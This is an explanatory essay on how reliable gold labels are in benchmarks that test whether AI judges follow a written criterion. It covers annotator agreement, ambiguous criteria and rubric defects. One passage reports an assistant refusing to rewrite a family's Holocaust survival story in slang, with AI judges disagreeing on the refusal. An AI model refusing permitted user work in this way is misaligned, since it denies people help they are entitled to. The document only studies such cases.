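# How reliable are the gold labels in benchmarks that test whether AI judges follow a stated criterion?

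## What a gold label claims and where it comes from

An AI judge is a model that scores or compares the output of other models. It may be an ordinary chat model instructed to pick the better of two answers, or a reward model, which developers train for scoring and then usually use to guide the training of another model. Reading thousands of answers by hand is slow and expensive, so developers use judges to rank competing models, choose the best of several drafts, and provide the scores for reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce answers that score well.

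Most reward models learn from pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person has marked the answer they preferred without giving a reason. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that the top comment on some Reddit forums is the funniest one, while on a mathematics forum it tends to be the most correct, so a model that learns from such votes picks up an unknown mixture of standards. The question given to annotators is also often incomplete. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) observes that the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the person asking is a doctor, and annotators who don't know who is asking must guess.

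Developers also want different things from different products, such as brief answers from a customer-service bot and detailed ones from a research assistant. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) notes that under the usual method, each new standard typically requires new preference data and a retrained reward model. A judge that accepts a written criterion at the time of use would need neither. The developer would type "prefer the more concise answer" and get scores based on that criterion.

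Several research groups have built benchmarks to test whether AI judges follow a stated criterion. Each item contains a criterion, a prompt, two or more responses and a stored answer called the gold label. A judge earns a point when its verdict matches the label. If the label is wrong, a judge can earn the point only by misapplying the criterion.

### One item, worked through

An item is a tuple $(c, q, r_A, r_B, y)$ of a criterion, a prompt, two responses, and a label $y$ that is either A or B. A judge's accuracy is the share of items on which its verdict equals $y$. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the benchmark LLMBar, which has no separate field for $c$ because the criterion is always which output follows the instruction. *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) attaches a list of criterion-label pairs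 to each pair of responses, so A can be the right answer for clarity and B for factual accuracy.

Here is an invented item.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Criterion | Prefer the response that tells the reader when to see a doctor. |
| Prompt | I twisted my ankle yesterday. What should I do? |
| Response A | Rest the ankle and keep it raised. Put ice on it for fifteen minutes at a time, wrap it in an elastic bandage, and start moving it gently once the pain allows. |
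| Response B | Rest it and put ice on it. If you can't put weight on the foot, see a doctor. |
| Gold label | B |

The criterion is whether the response gives a condition under which the reader should get medical help. Only Response B gives one (the foot won't take weight), so B wins, even though A offers more help to someone treating a sprain at home. A judge that picks A has probably graded the advice as a whole.

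If the criterion changes to "prefer the response that gives more detail on home care", the correct label becomes A, though the prompt and responses stay the same. Pitis and colleagues built a dataset of such reversals, called RPR ("reasonable preference reversal"). Their sample item asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response focuses on nutrition and history, the other on economics, and each is the correct choice under one of the two criteria. A judge that ignores the criterion picks the same response both times, so it gets one of the two right and scores 50% over the dataset. GPT-4 Turbo scored 50.2% on the test items without the criteria and 90.1% with them.

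### Three claims in one letter

Whoever records "B" as the gold label for the ankle item claims that the criterion decides the case, that the labeller read it correctly, and that only the criterion explains the answer. Any one of these claims can be false while the other two are true.

Suppose response A had ended with "see a doctor if it still hurts in a week". Both responses would then tell the reader when to get help, and the criterion would give no ground for ranking one above the other. A labeller who must answer A or B will still pick one. Annotators in *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) could record a tie instead. Over 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages, they did so in 94.6% of judgments on safety, 72.4% on truthfulness and 13.8% on overall quality. The safety figure is unsurprising, since two sensible answers to a harmless question seldom differ in how much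 harm they might do. Anyone who allowed only A or B would have had to drop all those tied judgments or pick a winner arbitrarily.

A hurried labeller may misread the criterion and pick A on the original ankle item because it gives the fuller medical advice. Even a careful labeller has to decide how large a difference must be before it counts. The non-English part of PRIMEAPE uses translations of the same twenty instructions, yet Mikhailov and colleagues report ties on naturalness in 2.5% of Hindi comparisons and 95.1% of French ones. The models may write French more evenly than Hindi, which would explain some of the gap, but its size suggests that the two sets of annotators also set different thresholds for a tie.

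AI judges show a similar spread. *Judging the Judges* (2026) examines cases in which several models disagreed when scoring the same response against explicit rubric items. In one case, the rubric required the response to say that nobody should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow, but the response concluded that overriding it could be justified. The paper attributes such disagreements to differences in strictness, since the wording was clear and some judges penalised a plain violation far more than others did.

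An item can also be useless even though its label is correct. If response B were lengthened until it beat A on home care too, B would still be the right answer, but a judge that had never seen the criterion would also choose it, so the item would no longer test whether a judge followed the criterion. *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (2026), which describes a method for making preference data, checks for this by having judges score every response once with the criterion and once without it. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) takes a related precaution. It presents the same input under two criteria and reports accuracy separately for inputs where the criteria imply the same label and inputs where they imply different ones. A model that ignores the criterion can do well when the labels match, but it must get at least one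 of the two wrong when they differ.

### Reliability and validity

Benchmark builders usually defend their labels by reporting how often independent labellers gave the same verdict. This measures the labels' reliability, which is separate from their validity. A label is valid if it is the verdict that the criterion, properly read, implies for the item.

A little arithmetic shows how far the one supports the other. Take two labellers and a set of items that each have a single correct answer, A or B. Let $d$ be the share of items on which the labellers disagree, and $b$ the share on which both are wrong. On every disagreement exactly one of them is wrong, so their average error rate is

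$$\bar{e} = \frac{d}{2} + b.$$

An agreement study measures $d$ and leaves $b$ unknown, so it gives a lower bound on the labellers' average error rate but no useful upper bound. If the labellers disagree on 10% of items, their average error rate is at least 5%. If they are also both wrong on another 8%, the average is 13%, but the agreement figure is still 90%.

The size of $b$ depends on why labellers err. They rarely have the same slip of attention on the same item, but shared habits can lead them all to the same wrong label. For example, three nurses might all choose response A on the ankle item because it describes proper care. Training can have the same effect. Before the main work on Multi-Crit, Xiong and colleagues had their annotators label twenty examples alone and then discuss them as a group until they reached consensus. This is sensible practice, but it raises agreement even if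 the group settles on the wrong reading. Wang and colleagues keep only unanimous labels to avoid "accidentally including labels that contain errors". This removes every item on which the annotators split, but it keeps any errors they all made.

Consistency within a single judge is even weaker evidence. Mikhailov and colleagues asked AI judges to give reasons along with their verdicts and found that the reasons could fully support a verdict that human annotators rejected.

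### Six benchmarks and the origin of their labels

Yu and colleagues named their benchmark RABench, and Wang and colleagues named theirs PrincipleBench. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) replaced the single criterion with a rubric, a checklist of yes/no requirements for a particular prompt.

| Benchmark | Builders | Criterion | Size | Source of the gold label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
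| LLMBar | Zeng and colleagues | Instruction following, for every item | 419 pairs | The authors, who examined each item |
| RPR | Pitis and colleagues | A sentence or short scenario, reversed within each pair | Over 20,000 comparisons | GPT-4 Turbo, with a small human check |
| RABench | Yu and colleagues | One of 50 hand-written principles | 1,002 rankings, equivalent to 31,806 pairs | Four language models, then two human checkers |
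| PrincipleBench | Wang and colleagues | A yes/no principle, such as avoiding repetition | 487 samples | Three human annotators, unanimous |
| Multi-Crit | Xiong and colleagues | Five criteria for open-ended tasks, five for reasoning | 425 prompts with images, 1,425 judgments | Three human annotators per item |
| RubricBench | Zhang and colleagues | A human-written rubric of 2 to 10 checks | 1,147 pairs | Human preferences attached to existing pairs |

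The people and models that produced these labels did not all answer the same question. For Multi-Crit, nine doctoral students in computer science compared pairs of responses on one criterion at a time and justified each choice in writing, which is close to what a judge does in the test. For LLMBar, Zeng and colleagues also compared outputs directly, but unlike ordinary annotators, they could change the items. When they found no objective winner in a pair, they edited the item until it had one or discarded it.

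PrincipleBench derives its gold labels from an earlier dataset, in which annotators flagged single responses for faults such as repetition, missing information or awkward phrasing. Wang and colleagues later reworded the flags as principles and paired a response that fulfilled a principle with one that didn't. The annotators never compared responses on a principle themselves. This method guards well against ties, because the annotators had already given the two responses opposite verdicts. However, the judge is given a wording that the annotators never saw.

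In RPR the label comes from the way the data were made. GPT-4 Turbo generated contexts and responses to fit each other, and Pitis and colleagues accepted that the right answer would be "rather 'easy'" to see in order to avoid invalid or ambiguous items. *BabelJudge* (2026) takes this approach further, but with general quality in place of a written criterion. It takes a good response, deliberately damages it and stores the undamaged version as the winner. Such labels need no annotator, but they depend on the assumption that the damage always makes the response worse.

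RABench stores rankings of responses, so its 31,806 pairs are far from independent. Ten models each tried to answer a prompt in line with a principle, and Yu and colleagues ranked the responses by a vote among four language models. Each ranking yields about 32 pairs on average, roughly the number that eight or nine responses produce. If a response that belongs at one end of a ranking of nine is placed at the other, all eight pairs that include it are labelled wrongly.

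RubricBench separates the label from the criterion the most. Zhang and colleagues selected hard pairs from existing datasets that already marked one response as preferred. Only then did annotators write the rubrics, working from the instruction alone without seeing the responses. This keeps the rubric from being tailored to the preferred response, but it leaves open, for each pair, whether the rubric favors the same response. An overall preference is a poor guide to any one quality. *JudgeProfile* (2026) illustrates this with a pair from a public voting site in which AI judges did not rate the preferred response higher on every attribute.

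Tests of this kind are recent. In their survey of earlier work on criterion-following for text-only judges, Xiong and colleagues cited two papers, which introduced RPR and PrincipleBench. Several more benchmarks appeared in 2026. *RubricEval* (2026) uses 3,486 instances to test a judge's verdicts on single rubric items. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) breaks 842 instructions into checklists. Human annotators, or a checking script where one existed, judged every response against every constraint. The benchmark stored a preference only where one response did at least as well as the other on every constraint and better on at least one. Annotators then reviewed these preferences and kept 71.2% of them. PRIMEAPE, from November, keeps ties as labels and publishes the annotators' written reasons, so readers can check why an annotator chose a label.

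## Criteria that do not settle which response is better

A gold label can be correct only if one response is better under the criterion, and many short criteria don't settle which is better for every pair. For example, "Prefer the response that is accurate and detailed" settles the comparison when one response is better on both counts, but not when the more detailed response contains a mistake. A benchmark builder therefore can't tell from the criterion alone whether an item has a right answer.

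One way to check an item is to list every reading of the criterion that a competent person could defend, then work out which response is better under each. If the same response is better under all of them, the item has a correct label. If the better response depends on the reading, the item is undetermined, and a label of A or B only records which reading the labeller used.

### Five ways to leave a pair open

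The invented pairs below all answer the earlier question about a twisted ankle.

| What is missing | Criterion | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A meaning for a vague word | Prefer the clearer response. | Rest it, ice it, wrap it, raise it. | Rest the ankle so that it can heal, and put ice on it to bring the swelling down. |
| A priority between two goals | Prefer the response that is accurate and detailed. | Put ice on it. | Put a heat pad on it for twenty minutes every three hours, then wrap it from the toes upwards. |
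| A threshold | Prefer the shorter response unless it leaves out something important. | Rest it and put ice on it. | Rest it, put ice on it and keep it raised. |
| The context | Prefer the response that suits the reader. | Ice, compression and elevation, then weight-bearing as tolerated. | Put ice on it, wrap it up and rest your foot on a cushion. |
| Agreement on a value | Prefer the response that shows more care for the reader. | Do not run on it this week. | Running on it this week could make it worse, but that is your decision. |

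In the pair on clarity, A is quicker to read and B includes an explanation, so either could be called clearer. In the pair on accuracy and detail, B gives more instructions but recommends heat, although the usual advice is to keep heat off a fresh sprain. In the pair on length, the choice depends on whether raising the ankle is important enough to justify three more words. A nurse might prefer the response with "weight-bearing as tolerated" and a twelve-year-old the one with the cushion, and the prompt doesn't specify who is asking. Some people think care means steering someone firmly away from a risk, and others think it means explaining the risk and letting them choose.

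Most of these criteria are underspecified. The developer knows what they want, or could easily decide, but hasn't written it down. They can fix such a criterion by adding a sentence, such as "accuracy comes before detail" or "the reader is a nurse".

People can disagree about what the criterion about care means, and adding more text to it won't end the disagreement. If the developer adds that care means warning firmly against risks, the labeller can choose A with confidence. But anyone who thinks care means respecting the reader's choice will reject that definition for the same reason they would have rejected the label.

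A benchmark builder may still impose a definition of care. The label is then correct under that definition, and a judge's score measures how well the judge follows it. But the score provides little evidence of whether the judge can recognise care, which is probably what a user would think it measures.

### Changing the criterion while the labels stay fixed

Yu and colleagues tested how far a judge's score can move when only the criterion changes. They used RM-Bench, an existing benchmark that pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one and stores the correct answer as the gold label. On its hard split, the correct answer is short and the incorrect one is detailed and well formatted. On the easy split, the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and on the normal split, the styles match. The judge was RewardAnything, a reward model they had trained to follow written criteria. They gave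 it eight criteria in turn without changing the pairs or labels.

| Criterion given to the judge | Easy (%) | Normal (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 82.6 | 50.4 | 20.5 |
| Length first, correctness for near-ties | 85.7 | 54.2 | 25.8 |
| Length and correctness count equally | 89.2 | 75.0 | 60.7 |
| Correctness first, length for ties | 89.1 | 85.2 | 81.6 |
| Correctness only | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.5 |
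| Vague: "Good responses are preferred" | 90.9 | 82.3 | 75.0 |
| Goals without rules: accurate and detailed | 87.1 | 74.5 | 65.8 |
| Goals with rules for ranking them | 91.8 | 84.4 | 77.9 |

Under "length only", RewardAnything scored 20.5% on the hard pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The label marks the correct answer, but the judge was told to ignore correctness. A judge that followed "length only" perfectly would always choose the long incorrect answer and score close to 0%. RewardAnything chose it in 79.5% of the hard pairs. When the criterion was correctness alone, it chose the correct answer in 82.5%. It therefore followed the two criteria about equally well, although one score is four times the other. The comparison is rough, because some hard pairs may differ more in formatting than in length. The other splits fit the same explanation, since under "length only" the judge scored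 82.6% where the correct answer was more elaborate and 50.4% where the answers differed little in style.

The 60.7% for equal weight is harder to interpret, because the hard pairs may have no right answer under that criterion. One response is correct but short and the other is long but incorrect, so each meets one of two equally weighted goals. A judge that recognized the tie and guessed would score 50%. The criterion also says that length and correctness matter equally but then ends with "Worst responses are short and concise," which, read literally, makes the incorrect answer the winner. Yu and colleagues interpret the result as a judge struggling to find the truly preferred answer without clear priorities, but this assumes that the stored label is right even though the criterion does not support it.

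In their comparison of vague and explicit criteria, listing two goals without rules lowered accuracy by 9.2 points on the hard split and 7.8 points on the normal split, relative to the vague criterion. The drop on the hard split may occur because "accurate and detailed" sets the goals against each other on these pairs, while "good" lets the judge fall back on its own habits, which happen to favour correctness. (In discussing the result, Yu and colleagues give the example "accurate and concise", under which the short correct answer would win on both counts.) But this would not explain the drop on the normal split, where the two answers have the same style and correctness should decide. So much of the drop may come from a judge that gives detail too much weight once the criterion mentions it, even on pairs that have a right answer.

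Adding rules raised the hard score to 77.9%, only 2.9 points above the score with the vague criterion. One rule is that a correct short response always beats an incorrect detailed one, which describes the pairs in the hard split. With that rule in the criterion, every hard pair has a clear answer, so the remaining errors are the judge's.

The experiment covers one judge. Yu and colleagues were studying how to write good criteria, so they didn't need to relabel the pairs, but a benchmark builder who attaches new criteria to old labels does. RubricBench adds human-written rubrics to pairs that already had a preference label, so it has this problem on every item where the rubric and the old label favor different responses.

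### Ambiguity in longer documents

Longer instructions may still leave it unclear which response is better. Two groups have looked for ambiguity in the longest ones in common use, the specifications and constitutions that AI companies write to govern how their models behave.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, studied OpenAI's specification. They paired values from a list of 3,307 and had language models write requests that force a choice between the two, such as a demand for a guarantee of cost savings with all the caveats removed. This produced over 300,000 scenarios. Twelve models answered them, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. For a scenario $x$ and a set of models $M$, the disagreement is

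$$D(x, M) = \max_{v \in \{v_1, v_2\}} \mathrm{STD}\left(\{r_i^{v}\}_{i \in M}\right),$$

where $r_i^{v}$ is the score of model $i$'s answer on value $v$. In other words, they took the standard deviation for each of the two values and kept the larger.

Three AI judges then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against the specification. By majority vote, all five models broke it in 9.7% of the scenarios where they disagreed most and 0.7% of those where they disagreed least. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues reason that if very different answers all break the rules, the rules may leave no acceptable answer. Difficult requests could also make ordinary mistakes more common, so the figures alone don't prove this, but the cases the researchers describe include real conflicts. In one, the rule to assume that users have good intentions favoured answering a risky research question, while the safety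 rules favoured refusing.

The three judges also disagreed with each other. Of 5,000 responses, Claude 4 Sonnet found a problem in 48.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 36.5% and o3 in 35.5%. Pairs of judges agreed 68% to 77% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects the agreement of three or more raters for chance, was 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues examined the disagreements and attributed most of them to different readings of the text rather than to oversights.

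Their examples include both underspecified and contestable rules. One user asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change and received an outline that omitted both. o3 accepted the outline because it contained no false statements, while Claude 4 Sonnet marked it inaccurate for leaving out established theories. OpenAI could settle this by stating in the specification whether omissions count as inaccuracies. Another user wanted a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in Gen-Z slang and emojis, and the assistant declined. Gemini 2.5 Pro approved the refusal, citing a rule that lets the assistant push back when a request runs against the user's interests. Claude 4 Sonnet disapproved on the grounds that the family owned the story and could transform it as they liked. OpenAI could write either verdict into the specification, but people who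 care about the other consideration would still think it wrong.

The rule that a response must take an "objective point of view" is also contestable. When asked about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, one model stressed fairness and another stressed the market. Both gave reasonable arguments, but according to the check, both broke the rule. A question like this may have no neutral answer, and a label for "the more objective response" would mostly reflect the labeller's views on pricing.

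A clear specification can also fail to rank two responses if it only separates acceptable responses from unacceptable ones. When a user asked how to build weapons for self-defence from household items, every OpenAI model refused. Some offered safer alternatives and others did not, but all passed the compliance check. A benchmark that turns such a specification into "choose the response that follows the specification better" needs a tie label or a further standard.

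Ordinary benchmark items would have lower rates than this study found, because the researchers designed its scenarios to create conflicts. But the study does show that a long criterion can still be ambiguous, since each added rule can clarify one case and conflict with another rule elsewhere.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) takes a legal approach to the problem and examines Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model with feedback based on written principles. At one stage, a model picks which of two responses better fits a randomly chosen principle, the same task that judges perform in criterion benchmarks. Some of the principles call for the response that is "most worthwhile" or "most acceptable". Others conflict. For example, an exercise that gathered principles from about 1,000 American adults produced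 one proposal that AI should be accepting of all races, religions and sexual orientations, and another that developers should not train it on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion.

Legal systems have several remedies for rules like these. Courts can strike down a law that is too vague to guide anyone's behaviour, and under one traditional canon they apply neither of two provisions that truly contradict each other. Legislatures and agencies can rewrite an ambiguous rule. Judges can also adopt shared methods of interpretation, such as following the text's plain meaning. He et al. built automated versions of two of these remedies. One repeatedly revises a rule to reduce disagreement about it, and the other keeps the rule unchanged but tells the model how to interpret it. They tested both on 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, using a panel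 of AI interpreters. Both remedies significantly lowered the entropy of the panel's judgments, a measure that is zero when everyone agrees and highest when they split evenly.

Rewriting a rule suits an underspecified criterion because it supplies the missing text. An interpretive instruction can also bring judges to the same verdict on a contestable criterion, but only because someone has chosen a method of interpretation for them. Both approaches measurably improved reliability, but their effect on validity remains untested.

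### Rubrics and the order of goals

A rubric can still be ambiguous, although dividing a broad criterion into smaller checks should leave less to interpretation. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents RIFT, a taxonomy of nine rubric failure modes, two of which concern ambiguity. The taxonomy came from 255 expert annotations of 85 rubrics.

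The first, subjective language, covers words such as "clear", "appropriate" or "engaging" when the criterion doesn't specify how to apply them. A checklist, a measurable threshold, an example or a decision rule is enough to avoid the label. For instance, a rubric might count an explanation as clear if it defines the term and gives one example.

Some of the criteria behind RABench look weak by this test. Yu and colleagues drew them from a pool of 200 principles, which they describe as clear, specific and actionable. Their published examples include valuing "a clear, well-organized information flow" and "coherent thought processes", with no indication of what qualifies. Labellers could still use these principles to separate a rambling response from an orderly one. But RABench ranks responses that capable models generated to follow the same principle, so many responses ranked next to each other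 probably follow it about equally well, and vague wording is least useful for deciding between them.

The other mode, ungrounded verification, applies when the criterion is clearly worded but the grader has nothing to check the response against. For example, "Totals are correct" is a clear requirement for thirty invoices, but a grader without the right totals must calculate them all or guess. A correct label exists in this case, though the labeller may not find it. There may be no correct label if the measuring standard is missing, as when a rubric requires exactly twenty pages without specifying the format.

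These defects are hard to spot automatically. Aich and colleagues rewrote sound rubrics to introduce one defect at a time and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name it. The model identified none of the 60 rubrics with ungrounded verification and recognised only 18% of the sound ones as sound. A model used to screen out ambiguous criteria is therefore likely to miss some and reject many good ones.

Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rubrics*, point out that a plain list of criteria also can't express priorities such as "consider style only if both answers are correct", because judges usually apply the items one by one and unconditionally. They studied rubrics that models write for themselves during judging and found that these can lower accuracy. Qwen3-8B, a small model, fell from 57.0% to 50.6% on the benchmark RewardBench 2 when it used its own rubrics. In a sample of its failures, another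 model classed 34.2% as missing criteria and 24.1% as misaligned or too rigid. Yue and colleagues blame this mainly on writing the rubric from the prompt alone, before seeing how the responses differ. They exempt the human-written rubrics that come with benchmarks from this criticism, but RubricBench's annotators also worked without seeing the responses, so their rubrics could omit the one difference that matters in a pair.

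When that happens, both responses may pass the same checks and get the same score. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), which applies RIFT to medical benchmarks, lists this as a separate failure called "Low Signal", in which the rubric gives nearly equal scores to responses of clearly different quality.

Numerical weights can break such ties, but the weights may be wrong. Aich and colleagues compared the weights in expert-written rubrics with the views of a five-member panel on which items were essential. They scored each item with the content validity ratio, a measure from educational testing:

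$$\mathrm{CVR}_i = \frac{n_i - N/2}{N/2},$$

where $n_i$ of the $N$ panel members call item $i$ essential. With five members, unanimous support gives 1, a 3–2 majority gives 0.2 and no support gives −1. In 10 of the 48 rubrics they could score, the weights ran against the panel's ranking, so the less essential items tended to earn more points. The panel consisted of expert personas generated by GPT-5.5, which makes this a disagreement between human authors and a model about what matters. It doesn't establish that the authors were wrong. It does mean that stating a priority can turn an undetermined item into one with a definite label that many readers would dispute.

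### Pairs built to have an answer

RPR avoids most of these problems by creating the criteria and responses together. Pitis and colleagues began with about 42,000 prompts that had no single correct answer. For each one, GPT-4 Turbo wrote two criteria and two responses, so that response A would clearly be better under one criterion and response B under the other. Both responses had to be good, and each criterion had to be one that a fair number of people might hold.

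The instructions also ruled out pairs of directly opposed criteria. A criterion about brevity, for example, could not be paired with one about elaboration, only with one from an unrelated category. In the sample about pineapple on pizza, each response addresses the topic of one criterion and mostly ignores the other, so a labeller has little to weigh.

GPT-4 Turbo then reviewed each proposal against five requirements, with instructions to expect most proposals to fail and to treat any ambiguity as a failure. About 32,000 prompts passed. Next, the model wrote a scenario of up to 100 words for each criterion, describing a user whose situation implies the criterion without stating it. For example, a student entering a business competition would want the economic essay. After more filtering, 10,167 pairs remained for training and 1,000 for testing.

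Pitis and colleagues checked the labels by answering 100 items with stated criteria and 100 with scenarios, without seeing the stored answers and with the responses in random order. They agreed with the label on 97% of the criterion items (95% confidence interval 93.7% to 100%) and 95% of the scenario items (90.7% to 99.3%). These results are strong for a small sample, but the people answering had designed the dataset and knew that each response was written to suit one criterion. They could therefore look for the intended match, which is easier than judging the pair from scratch. Outside annotators would have provided a better test.

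The drawback, as Pitis and colleagues expected, is that the items are easy. With the criterion in view, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct scored 92.5%, and a 7-billion-parameter model that they trained on RPR data reached 98.5%, slightly above their own agreement with the labels. That leaves almost no room to tell good judges apart. Scenarios are harder for models that haven't trained on the data. GPT-4 Turbo scored 74.8% on scenarios, about 15 points below its score on stated criteria, although human agreement with the labels was only two points lower. Judges therefore seem to have real difficulty working out an unstated standard from a description of the user, and a builder can test this with fairly reliable labels.

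The design also limits what RPR covers. Its instructions banned criteria about the "level of detail" or "simplicity" of a response as too superficial, though developers often want to control these qualities. A high score on RPR shows that a judge can apply a specific criterion when one response was written to satisfy it. The score gives little information about how well the judge can compare two responses that were both written to be concise and differ by a sentence.

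### Keeping ambiguous items and scoring them differently

Some would argue that benchmark builders shouldn't remove ambiguity at all. Developers write vague criteria and users leave out context, so a judge tested only on clear-cut pairs hasn't been tested on many of the cases it will have to judge. Ambiguity can also be deliberate. He et al. note that lawmakers often choose a broad standard over a rigid rule because it adapts better to unforeseen cases. A developer who writes "be considerate" may likewise want the judge to use discretion.

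This is a good argument for keeping undetermined items, but it doesn't justify giving them a single gold label. With a single label, a judge's score on such an item depends on whether it shares the labeller's reading, even though another reading is just as reasonable.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, propose a different way to collect the answers. Instead of forcing raters to choose one option, they let them mark every option that they consider reasonable. The choice of method can reverse the result. Suppose that 40 out of 100 raters think only A is defensible, and the other 60 would accept either response but pick B if they must choose. In the notation of Guerdan and colleagues, and assuming that nobody makes a careless mistake, the forced choices are

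$$O = F\theta = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 \\ 0 \\ 0.6 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 \\ 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The vector $\theta$ gives the shares of raters who accept only A, only B, or both, and the matrix $F$ describes how each group answers when it has to choose. Suppose 40 of 100 raters accept only A, and the other 60 accept both but choose B when they have to pick one. The majority label is then B, and a judge that picks A is marked wrong, even though all 100 raters accept A and 40 reject B.

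Guerdan and colleagues tested the practical effect with five commercial models that rated the toxicity of online comments from the Civil Comments dataset. The usual validation method selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for several reasonable answers. The comparison depends on their own definition of good performance, and it covers ratings of single texts, not pairs compared under a stated criterion. But they attribute the problem to people and models resolving the same doubt differently when they must choose, and that explanation applies equally to a choice between A and B.

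A benchmark could also test directly whether a judge detects that a criterion does not settle which response is better. Pitis and colleagues tried something close to this by telling judges that they were playing a game of nonsense and that their ratings should be random. A judge that rated at random would match the stored preferences 50% of the time. On pairs from the voting site Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 Turbo matched 49.8%, while UltraRM, a conventional reward model, matched 71.8% and so seems to have kept to its usual preferences. Llama 3 70B matched only 28.9%, but this may not be a failure, because the instruction also said that the response should not make sense. A judge that consistently chose the less sensible answer was following that part of the instruction.

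A tie option would not fully solve the problem. A tie means that the responses are equally good under the criterion, as when two ankle answers give the same advice about seeing a doctor. For the pair about running on the ankle, most people would have a definite opinion about which response is more caring, but they would disagree with each other. To record this disagreement, a benchmark has to store more than one acceptable verdict, along with the reading of the criterion that supports each.

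## What annotator agreement shows and what it hides

The simplest measure of annotator agreement is percent agreement, the share of items on which two labellers gave the same verdict. It is hard to compare between studies because labellers also agree by chance, at a rate that depends on how often they use each label. Two people who toss coins to choose between A and B will agree on about half the items. If each picks A at random nine times out of ten, they will agree on about 82% ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$).

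Cohen's kappa corrects for this luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance if each labeller kept their own overall mix of verdicts but assigned them to items at random. Kappa is 1 when the labellers always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance. The two people who write "A" without reading have 82% agreement and a kappa of about zero.

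### What 89% agreement means in RABench

Yu and colleagues showed two annotators each ranking that the four language models had settled on for RABench. The annotators decided independently whether the ranking reflected the principle. They agreed 89% of the time, with a kappa of 0.57. Rearranging the formula gives the chance agreement:

$$p_e = \frac{p_o - \kappa}{1 - \kappa} = \frac{0.89 - 0.57}{1 - 0.57} \approx 0.74.$$

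Chance agreement is this high only when one verdict is much more common than the other. If both annotators approved rankings at the same rate $a$, then $a^2 + (1-a)^2 \approx 0.74$, which makes $a$ about 0.85. (A rate of 0.15 also solves the equation, but the annotators would then have rejected most of the rankings.) Out of 100 rankings, the verdicts would fall roughly like this:

| | Second annotator approves | Second annotator rejects |
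|---|---|---|
| First annotator approves | 79.4 | 5.5 |
| First annotator rejects | 5.5 | 9.6 |

When one annotator approved a ranking, the other did too in about 94% of cases, but they agreed on rejections only about 64% of the time. The 89% overall agreement therefore comes mostly from rankings that both approved. The annotators were much less consistent in identifying faulty rankings, which was the purpose of the check. Yu and colleagues kept only the rankings that both approved, about 79% of the candidates by this estimate.

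Kappa also depends on the mix of verdicts. If the annotators had approved half the rankings and still agreed on 89%, kappa would have been 0.78. RABench's 0.57 therefore can't be compared directly with the kappa of a benchmark where verdicts A and B are about equally common. The annotators also judged a finished ranking made by a model instead of writing their own, so their agreement does not show whether two people would have ranked the responses in the same order.

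### LLMBar's check of 80 items

In 2023, Zeng and colleagues sampled 80 items from LLMBar and had two co-authors label each one. Neither had curated the data or knew the gold labels. They agreed on 75 of the 80 (94%), including 18 of the 20 "natural" items, which came from existing preference datasets, and 57 of the 60 "adversarial" items, in which the worse output tends to look better on the surface.

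With a sample this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 86% to 97%. The result also implies an error rate for each annotator, if the two err independently and equally often. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so

$$2e(1-e) = \frac{5}{80}, \qquad e \approx 0.03.$$

Each annotator would therefore be wrong on about 3% of items, with a confidence interval of about 1.4% to 7.5%.

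The 94% measures how often the annotators agreed with each other, not how often they agreed with the stored label. Two annotators could choose the same output on an item where the label marks the other one. This was probably rare, since the curators examined every item, but it can't be confirmed from an agreement figure.

Zeng and colleagues compared their best GPT-4 prompt's score on the adversarial items, 82.8%, with the 95% human agreement. But a judge's score measures accuracy against the labels, and two independent annotators who agree on 95% of items would each be right on about 97%. Human agreement is therefore not an upper limit on accuracy. On the natural items, all nine GPT-4 prompts scored between 91.5% and 96%, above the human agreement of 90%. That doesn't show that GPT-4 applied the criterion better than the human annotators did. The 90% also comes from agreement on 18 of 20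 items, which gives a confidence interval from about 70% to 97%.

Zeng and colleagues contrast their result with the human agreement reported for two earlier benchmarks of general preference, 63% for MT-Bench and 66% for AlpacaFarm. If chance agreement is 50% in all three cases, the kappas are about 0.88 for LLMBar, 0.26 for MT-Bench and 0.32 for AlpacaFarm. Part of the gap presumably comes from LLMBar's narrower criterion, since which output follows the instruction is less a matter of taste than which is better. But the curators had also edited or removed items without an objective winner, and the annotators were co-authors who knew the benchmark's purpose, so the comparison doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

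### Keeping only the labels that annotators share

Some benchmark builders also use agreement to decide which labels to keep. Wang and colleagues kept a label in PrincipleBench only if all three annotators agreed on it, and then kept only pairs whose two responses had opposite labels.

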